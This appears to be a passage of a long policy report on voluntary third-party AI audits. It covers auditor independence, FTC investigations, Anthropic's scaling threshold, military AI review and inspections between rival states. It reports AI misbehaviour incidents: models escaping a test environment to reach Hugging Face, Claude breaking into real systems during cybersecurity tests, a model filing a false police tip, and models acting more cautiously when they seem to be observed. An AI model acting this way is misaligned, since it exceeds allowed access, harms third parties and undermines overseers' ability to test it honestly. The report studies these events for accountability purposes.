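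Another team could still check parts of an AI audit by rerunning a sample of the tests, confirming that the logs match the published scores, or interviewing a few of the same staff. That team would have to account for models reacting to their testers. Krywko reports that researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that frontier models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they appeared to be talking to employees of an AI company. Similarly, factories knew the date of an ordinary audit and could run their filters that day. That is one reason to make the second visit unannounced, though the developer would have to allow it.

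### Safeguards that bind the auditor

Rules for auditors are the easiest for a voluntary scheme to impose, because auditors can adopt them without the developer's permission. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, says that frontier companies should not own, govern or have other significant business with the organisations that evaluate them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. An auditor can also refuse to hold shares in the companies it examines. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts, but the company can still decline to invite a critical auditor back.

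Disclosure of interests is just as easy to require, but its value depends on what auditors are asked. Under the forum's AEF-1 standard, evaluators state whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. One member of METR's team at Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer on the form was correctly "No" under the standard. METR does not seem to have hidden this, since Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for it. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous four years as relevant.

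Bak-Coleman also points to ties with competitors. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but readers would want to know that a harsh report on OpenAI could help one of Goodfire's investors. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

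Accreditation would test auditors' competence as well as their independence. A private body can accredit auditors without any law, and accountants have begun to move toward this. The American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company now offer a joint product that combines an established examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. But a developer that dislikes the accredited auditors can hire someone else, unless its customers or the scheme require accreditation.

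### Safeguards that need the company's consent

The other safeguards take power away from the company, so it has to agree to them. Under the terms proposed in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, evaluators could publish their findings and evidence without company approval, after a time-limited redaction process that allows removals only for a short list of reasons, such as security and customers' privacy. The terms would also protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits and provide funding that continues after an unflattering report. A scheme could require its members to accept these terms, but companies could decline to join. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards doubts that this limit will be respected, and told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one."

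Pooled funding would break the link between a particular report and a particular fee. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a shared fund because many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they assess. The money would have to come voluntarily from developers or donors. Donations create their own conflicts of interest, since a wealthy donor may also own shares in AI companies. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets such stakes go undisclosed.

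The proposal closest to the Gujarat system is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that accredits auditors, collects fees from developers that opt in, and assigns an auditor to each audit. A developer could no longer choose a lenient auditor, and the assigned auditor would have little reason to please the developer.

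Because developers opt in, though, some of the auditor's dependence on them would shift to the clearinghouse. If its auditors were strict, developers could stop paying the fees that support it, so its managers might prefer auditors who keep members happy. The clearinghouse could reduce this danger by signing members up for several years and announcing when one leaves. A voluntary scheme can therefore copy the form of the Gujarat reforms, but it can't force developers to accept the auditor they are assigned, as factories in Gujarat had to.

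Making audits compulsory would not be enough either. Gujarat's old system was compulsory, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

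### Who may audit under the Accord

The Accord uses the word "independent" but includes none of these safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap because the agreement does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then audit them.

Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and says so in the article. Desai's suggested remedies, including minimum qualifications, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation, would favour firms like Schellman over newer research groups. The criticism still holds because anyone can check that the Accord's terms contain no such definitions. Desai also concedes that assurance firms don't have all the skills required. They know how to examine governance and internal controls,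 while technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them.

Few teams have both kinds of skill. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match each role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Governments have begun to help. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, published best-practice guidance for evaluators. Guidance can improve existing auditors, but it won't train enough new ones by 31 December, when all six signatories of the Accord are due to have engaged an auditor. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and covered only one question.

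A shortage of good auditors should make them more independent, because a company can't easily replace them, but only if the company has to hire a good one. With no minimum qualification, a signatory that finds METR too critical or too busy can turn to a firm with little experience of frontier models and still keep its promise. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool of auditors further, since the large consulting firms that have staff to spare may also do other business with AI developers.

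## What follows when an audit finds a problem or a promise is broken

Even a competent and independent auditor cannot make a developer fix the problems it finds. The developer will act on a finding only if ignoring it would be worse for the developer than acting on it. The Accord sets no penalties, so any consequences have to come from customers, insurers, directors, investors or a public authority using powers that predate the AI industry.

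### Consequences without an audit law

The mildest consequence is that the company corrects itself, as Anthropic has done with its published reports. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work it was given. METR assessed the 11 February version, received a revised one on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match.

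Rewriting a report takes little effort. The more demanding corrections of 2026 followed incidents that had become public. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face. Rep. Casar's office, in the US House of Representatives, later published a letter noting that OpenAI had quarantined the research model at the centre of the incident. OpenAI had also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. This counts against the prediction that a developer in a race will always carry on. But the Hugging Face incident had a victim and extensive press coverage, and a confidential audit finding may have neither.

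Customers can punish a developer only for findings they hear about, and the Accord doesn't require anyone to tell them. A large buyer could write a contract that requires the developer to disclose serious findings and lets the buyer leave if the problem remains after, say, ninety days. Insurers can also raise premiums, exclude a risk, or refuse to renew until the company fixes the problem, and they may be able to refuse a claim if the company hid a finding when it applied for cover.

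That threat works best on companies that need insurance. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale shows $131 billion on hand. A company that rich can pay for most ordinary accidents itself, and a catastrophe could exceed what any insurer would cover.

The board has more direct power, since it can delay a release or dismiss an executive. Directors also have a legal reason to read audit reports. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who in bad faith ignore warnings of serious trouble. Boeing's directors settled such a suit over the 737 MAX aircraft for $237.5 million in 2021. An auditor's written finding would make it hard for directors to claim later that they had not been warned. Still, these suits rarely succeed, and the money goes to the company, so they do little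 for members of the public harmed by an AI system.

A board's independence also depends on the independence of the people who can replace it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold the company to its public mission, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

### How a public promise gains legal force

No US federal law required the Accord's six signatories to promise an audit, but federal law does limit what they can say about one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under the test it has used since 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would matter to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A developer is free to have no audit, but it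 could break the law by advertising a full independent audit when the auditor had only read a summary.

The FTC has used this power against a voluntary certification scheme. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it re-examined every holder each year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly check more than a thousand times between 2006 and 2013, and the company settled for $200,000. So an auditor, as well as the company it audits, can be liable for overstating what it does. But the case came years after the first missed checks, and the payment was small.

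A first case against a company often ends in an order about its future conduct, and the large penalties come when the company breaks that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. That order had required outside assessments every two years, but they did not prevent the alleged violations.

Separate rules bar a company from misleading investors about facts that matter to the value of its shares. The rules are strictest for the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. If that document contains an important falsehood, buyers can recover losses from the company without proving intent. Anthropic's safety policy is voluntary, but Anthropic could be liable if it made a false statement to investors about whether it had met one of the policy's thresholds.

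A company that makes a sincere forecast that turns out to be wrong usually hasn't misled anyone, unless it left out facts that undermined the forecast. Courts are less forgiving when a company warns that something "may" happen and it already has.

A pledge that AI companies made at the White House is probably not a contract, because the companies made no bargain with anyone who could enforce it. A customer or insurer can make the same pledge enforceable by writing it into a contract, but the public gains little if the two sides settle any dispute privately.

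All these laws concern what a company has said or agreed to, and set no minimum level of safety. They also give a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague language, since a court would struggle to find "we take safety seriously" false. An auditor can counter this by refusing to assess a claim until the company makes it specific enough that it could be shown to be false.

### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

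The FTC's interest in OpenAI and Anthropic became public the day after the Accord. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked the investigation to scrutiny of security incidents that the public had not known about. On 14 October the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, as *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported.

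Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises the demands, as described by one unnamed person familiar with the investigation. Each is more than fifty pages long and covers documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC planned to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations. Later in October, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

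None of this establishes that either company deceived anyone. The FTC is demanding documents to find out whether it has a case, and it may decide that it doesn't. It asked for both marketing materials and incident records, which suggests that it wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. A deception case might be difficult to make, because several of the best-known incidents happened during testing, and the agency would have to connect them to a claim about the products people bought.

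The FTC's demands show that a government agency can order an AI developer to hand over internal records without any AI law. If a company ignores a demand, the agency can ask a court to enforce it. The letter from Rep. Casar's office had less force. An earlier letter, dated 10 August, had asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a company involved in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and whether anyone was responsible for reading the logs. Anthropic's reply did not address the question, so the second letter repeated it.

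This power could also affect voluntary audits. If the "third-party AI organizations" on the FTC's list include evaluators, confidential audit files may become evidence against the companies that commissioned them. Bad findings would then carry more weight, but cautious companies would also have a reason to commission audits that produce fewer documents.

### The threshold statement of 10 November

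Anthropic's statement to investors about its own rate of progress is the best recent test of whether outside review changes what a company admits. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls "a voluntary framework", has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, plausibly because of AI. Further acceleration must also seem likely.

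| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic reports that AI is speeding up progress by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Its first public filing warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | An amended filing adds that this has already happened once, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its two reviews |
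| 9 November | Anthropic writes that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | A second amended filing states that Anthropic has met the threshold |

Anthropic's stated basis was "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than what it had observed from current models. The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible because the first concerns one model and the second concerns the company's direction. It also makes sense to count expectations, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time a benchmark shows it, and a company that waits for proof will act late.

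Anthropic must have seen METR's text before publication, because it redacted it. The day after METR published its reviews, Cotra, who had not worked on the project or seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that METR's work contributed to this, but does not prove it.

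But the wording was already changing on 2 November, before METR published anything, and Anthropic did not mention METR when it gave its reason. METR had also not told the company that its August judgement was wrong. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. Anthropic also had newer data of its own and had just finished assessing a new model.

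Another possible explanation is securities law. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and its amendment of 10 November dropped a sentence from the earlier filing: "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." A careful lawyer would ask for the change of 2 November, which replaced a warning about what might happen with an admission that it had. METR may still have influenced the wording, since a published outside estimate of about two would make the old wording riskier to keep. The public record shows only that the review came first, and showing that METR had an influence would require internal drafts or minutes from the company.

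Outsiders also can't easily check whether Anthropic was right. It did not name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected from them, and its forecasts were among the material it had removed from METR's report. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The practical consequences were modest too. Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Under its policy, it plans to record critical development activity and have AI search the records for threats from staff or AI systems. It also plans more security research and more demanding tests of its models' alignment. These measures could be valuable, but none requires Anthropic to slow down.

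### Promises that a company withdraws

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, but in February 2026 the company dropped this unilateral commitment. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on with weaker safeguards, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be no safer. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and the company writes of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

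Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus. Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

Critics reply that Anthropic is helping to create the race it gives as its reason. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports on a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cite the February decision as evidence.

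A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. If the company can cancel the promise for that reason, outsiders should have given it little weight from the start. Anthropic's reasoning about competition may well be correct, and an honest withdrawal is better than a promise the company would secretly break. Laws against deception don't help much here, because a company that openly withdraws a promise about its future conduct has not necessarily misled anyone.

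A company can also withdraw gradually. Anthropic lists three new versions of its policy that took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. It publishes a marked-up copy of each revision, so readers can see what changed. An auditor who compares conduct only with the current version could truthfully report full compliance even after the company had removed the hardest requirement. To be useful, the report would have to list what the company had deleted since the last audit.

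### The false tip in Philadelphia

All these consequences depend on someone noticing the problem. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form there indicating that it might have information about a case.

The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, states that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the event. The police learned of it after 81 days, and the public learned of it two days later.

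Anthropic gave its public account in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of misbehaviour and concludes that the known cases had minimal effects. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to protect their systems. It briefed the White House, notified each agency and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. These steps were a substantial correction that no audit law required.

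No known outside review at the time was likely to catch the tip. The Accord did not yet exist. Jurkovic and colleagues relied on Anthropic's internal Risk Report, whose coverage ended three days before the tip. METR's larger team arrived in August to study the speed of research and had no reason to read logs of a model filling in web forms.

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* states that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the search had overlooked. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across those transcripts in August while gathering material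 for METR. Preparing for outside review therefore helped uncover the case before the reviewers had read anything.

Anthropic next scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and reported on 9 September that it had found nothing else as severe. By then the tip was more than seven weeks old. The public record doesn't show whether the scan left out that transcript, the scan missed it, or Anthropic considered a web form too minor to count.

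An auditor would probably not have found one false tip among hundreds of millions of transcripts. It would have had a better chance of finding the weakness behind the tip, by asking which tests ran on the live internet, who checked what the models sent, and how soon they checked it. An auditor reviewing controls under the Accord could ask those questions if the company agreed to include its internal tests.

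METR's next investigation came closer to this. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement that gave METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the four break-ins. The agreement ran for eight weeks, and METR could continue after that only if Anthropic agreed.

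## Whether voluntary audits can reach military AI

An auditor of a military system would need permission from the armed forces that use it, and they have stronger reasons to refuse than a company does.

Suppose an army adapts a commercial model to label vehicles in drone footage as civilian or military, and an officer relies on the labels when deciding whether to strike. An outside auditor would want to know how often the system labels a bus as a troop carrier, how often the officer notices the error, and who approved the system for this use.

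### Why military systems are harder to audit

An army may not admit that an AI system exists, let alone where it operates or what footage its engineers used to train it. Outsiders cannot ask to audit a system they don't know about. Civilian developers keep secrets too, but they have to tell customers roughly what they sell.

Publishing a weakness is also more dangerous. If an auditor finds that the system overlooks trucks with a certain pattern painted on the roof, an enemy who reads the report could repaint its trucks within days, while the army might need months to fix the fault. The findings from which the public would learn most about the system are often the most dangerous for an army to release.

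General-purpose models create a different problem, because an auditor can't tell from examining a model how an army uses it. The same model might summarise patient notes for a hospital and help an intelligence officer draw up a list of targets. The evidence of military use is in the army's logs and its officers' memories, and the developer may have no access to either.

Software is also easy to change after an inspection. An army can install a new version, rewrite the model's instructions, or lower the confidence threshold for labeling a vehicle as military. Such changes may take minutes and leave no trace visible to outsiders. This is one reason why inspecting AI is harder for rival states than counting missiles.

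Finally, few customers would reward openness. A defence ministry can run its own tests and gains little from a public report. The people most at risk from a mistaken strike are not customers, and many live in another country. Insurers can't provide the missing incentive either, since ordinary commercial policies usually exclude war. An army does have a strong interest in whether its systems work, because its own soldiers may die if they don't. Its incentives are weaker when a system works well militarily but harms civilians or breaks the law.

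### What states have agreed to

The oldest relevant check is in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers typically study the design, the intended use and the test results. They ask, for example, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. They can approve the weapon, reject it or approve it with restrictions.

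Article 36 binds the states that have joined the treaty, but the review is a first-party check. The state picks the reviewers and doesn't have to disclose their conclusion to anyone, and no inspector confirms that a review took place. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure. AI makes the reviews harder, because an update may change a system enough to require a new review. A system that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon, so the lawyers might never see it.

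States have since endorsed several texts specifically about military AI, none of them legally binding.

| Text | Who accepted it | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (1977) | More than 170 parties to the protocol, including China and Russia | United States, India, Israel |
| REAIM "Call to Action", The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 states, including the United States and China | Russia |
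| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States | China, Russia, India |
| REAIM "Blueprint for Action", Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 states, including the United States | China, Russia |
| REAIM "Pathways to Action", A Coruña, 2026 | 45 states, including Britain and France | United States, China, Russia, India, Israel |

The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. It also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse the declaration say they will conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and test systems throughout their working lives. The declaration mentions auditing, but asks only that the methods and data be "auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Those personnel work for the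 state whose system they would audit, and no outside body checks whether states keep these commitments.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began, have lost support among the most powerful states. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that the 2026 document was the first that neither the United States nor China backed. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 signed at the summit, and a later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names 45. An expert commission had recommended a permanent dialogue between states and a shared network of experts, but the final text included neither.

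The 2026 text encourages states to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", as Dawn reported. Each state decides what that condition rules out. Even if a state described its oversight in detail, other states would have no way to check how well it worked.

The European Union's AI Act does not fill this gap, because it excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever develops them. A general-purpose model on the civilian market remains subject to the Act even if an army also uses it. European regulators can therefore ask the developer about the model in the drone example, but the Act gives them no authority over the army's targeting system.

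### What the US government tests

The closest thing to outside testing of militarily important AI happens before models are publicly released. On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the centre had completed more than forty evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do without restrictions. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

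This is deeper access than most outside researchers get, but the results lead only to "voluntary product improvements", and the public soon learned less about them. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed a description of the three agreements from its website in May without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. In a letter his office released on 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for publication to resume. Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, complained that CAISI was also withholding findings about Chinese models, which the need to protect American companies' secrets would hardly explain.

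President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a second channel. It describes the process in three steps.

1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out or assist with cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered".
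3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to thirty days before they release it to other trusted partners.

The order bars using this process to create a compulsory licence. An earlier draft called for ninety days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), but the administration abandoned it after companies complained of overregulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned Congress that the voluntary design could leave gaps if a major developer declined, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to identify the risks.

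Participation may also be less than fully voluntary. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government had effectively taken two Anthropic models off the market in June by applying export controls, then worked with the company on their security before they became available again. A developer that knows this has good reason to join a review that no law requires.

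### Why the framework stayed private

The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August and showed it to selected companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and an adversary could learn which abilities the NSA worries about. But the order did not make the framework itself classified. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini could not establish whether the motive for withholding it was national security, a wish to avoid outside advice, or something else.

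Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit versions close to public release. That makes sense for protecting the public, but reviewers learn little about a version that a military unit later adapts.

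In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including the consumer advocates Public Citizen and the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They accepted that some portions might have to stay confidential, but argued that secrecy favours the largest companies over smaller ones and that Congress needs the text while it writes its own rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote, "We can't have secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech". Secrecy could also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies would not opt in to a framework they had not seen.

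The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Publishing rules about how long a review lasts, who may attend and how a developer can dispute the result would help an enemy very little. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a reviewed model met a demanding standard or officials merely looked at it.

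### Why this is not an audit of military use

Publishing the framework would not make it an audit of military AI. CAISI and the NSA assess what a criminal or a foreign state could do with a company's model, while an auditor of military use would assess what the country's own forces do with it. In the drone example, a model could be harmless when used by a hacker and still mislabel buses.

The government is also no longer a third party when it tests a system that its own forces operate. The NSA has a particular conflict of interest because it is part of the Pentagon and breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws is both a danger and a tool to the NSA. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* adds that outsiders will struggle to contest judgements made inside a secretive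 agency.

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum on the government's own use of AI for national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It requires these systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also calls for a test range and standard testing methods, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. The Pentagon is to submit its testing methods through the director of the NSA, who also decides which commercial models the June order covers. A classified annex deals with the most sensitive issues.

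Two former officials disagree with critics who would see this as a retreat from safety. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, says the memorandum brings testing in-house and requires both speed and safeguards. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks accountability through the chain of command is the right approach and notes that experts from both parties have long supported it. But he says it works only if "the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances", and doubts that many people trust this White House to do so. An outside audit would be most useful where that trust is missing, but the memorandum doesn't provide for one.

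### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier could try to make outside audits a condition of sale. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests this would be difficult, although Anthropic was asking for limits on use, not an audit.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon later wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to companies linked to adversaries such as China. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though MeriTalk reported that they could still use it elsewhere.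 Two rivals, OpenAI and xAI, had accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a judge in California ruled for the company and called one designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider it a national security risk to keep building Claude into its systems. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

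Even a complete victory in court would have given Anthropic little power over contract terms. A court can stop the government from punishing a supplier unlawfully, but the Pentagon can still buy from a company that asks for less. Suppliers would have more power if they all insisted on the same condition, and in this case two did not. The June memorandum weakens them further by directing agencies to bring in models from several vendors quickly. It also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

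One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable, degrade, or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon has a good reason for this, since soldiers can't rely on a tool that a supplier might switch off during a battle. But the rule also means a developer whose auditor finds a serious fault may have to wait for permission before fixing the military version.

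The memorandum doesn't forbid outside audits. The army might accept an audit more readily than a limit on use, because an audit doesn't stop it from doing anything, but it would have to show its secrets to outsiders. The Pentagon told Anthropic that its proposed limits were unnecessary because existing law and military policy already covered them. It could give a similar answer to a supplier that wanted an audit.

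The dispute also shows why a limit on use is worth little without a way to check compliance. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two conditions, the company would have had to take the Pentagon's word that it was following them, unless it had some way to learn what was happening on classified networks.

### What partial audits could add

Defenders of voluntary auditing can reply that an audit can be useful without reaching every secret. The most practical option is to audit the civilian base model that military systems share. This needs only the developer's consent, and an auditor engaged under the Accord could do some of it. If the base model invents details when an image is blurred, or contains a hidden instruction that an attacker planted in its training data, the adapted version may well have the same fault. One good audit could therefore help many users, including armies that would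 never admit an auditor.

The conclusions of an audit of the base model would not extend to the whole military system. The army may have removed safeguards, retrained the model on secret footage and connected it to other software, and any of these changes could introduce a fault or hide one. Concluding that the targeting system is safe because the base model passed its audit would be one of the "abstraction errors" that Brundage and colleagues warn about. The audit also can't show whether officers have time to question the system's labels.

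Auditors with security clearances could examine the system itself. CAISI's agreements already provide for testing in classified settings, so testers can evidently work with frontier models in a secure facility. But the government grants and can revoke clearances, so a cleared auditor has much the same reason to be lenient as one that depends on a company for access. A lenient auditor is also less likely to be exposed, because hardly anyone else can read the evidence. Sending the full report to the congressional committees that control the defence budget would help, since their members could question the Pentagon in private and withhold money, but the public might learn only that an audit had taken place.

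Inspectors general are better placed to examine how the armed forces use AI. They investigate waste, abuse and misconduct from inside US government departments, and report to Congress as well as to the head of the department. The Pentagon's inspector general has a legal right to the Pentagon's records and has audited AI work before. In 2020, the office reported that military units and contractors had not consistently protected the data and technology behind their AI projects. It published the report with some passages removed, so at least part of a military AI audit can be made public.

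The defence secretary can block an audit that touches on operational plans or intelligence, though Congress must be told. The president can also try to remove an inspector general who causes trouble. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen of them, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Inspectors general may also lack staff who understand frontier models, and outside experts with security clearances could fill that gap.

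An inspector general does not depend on voluntary participation, however, because Congress gave the office statutory power to demand records from an unwilling military unit. A private auditor examining the same targeting system would have to leave if the army asked.

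## Whether states that distrust each other can rely on voluntary verification

Foreign inspectors can enter a country's AI facilities only if its government agrees. Congress can give an official the right to demand the Pentagon's records, but no authority can give the United States and China the right to demand each other's. Even treaty inspections depend on consent, since states choose whether to join. But once a state has joined, it must allow the inspections it agreed to, and the other members can treat a refusal as a breach. In a purely voluntary scheme, a state can turn inspectors away without breaking any commitment.

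Suppose the American and Chinese governments each announce that nobody on their territory will train an AI model above a certain size for the next two years. Each would want proof that the other was keeping its word, because a state that held back alone could fall behind. Each would also hesitate to let the other's experts near its most valuable computers.

### What an inspection gives away

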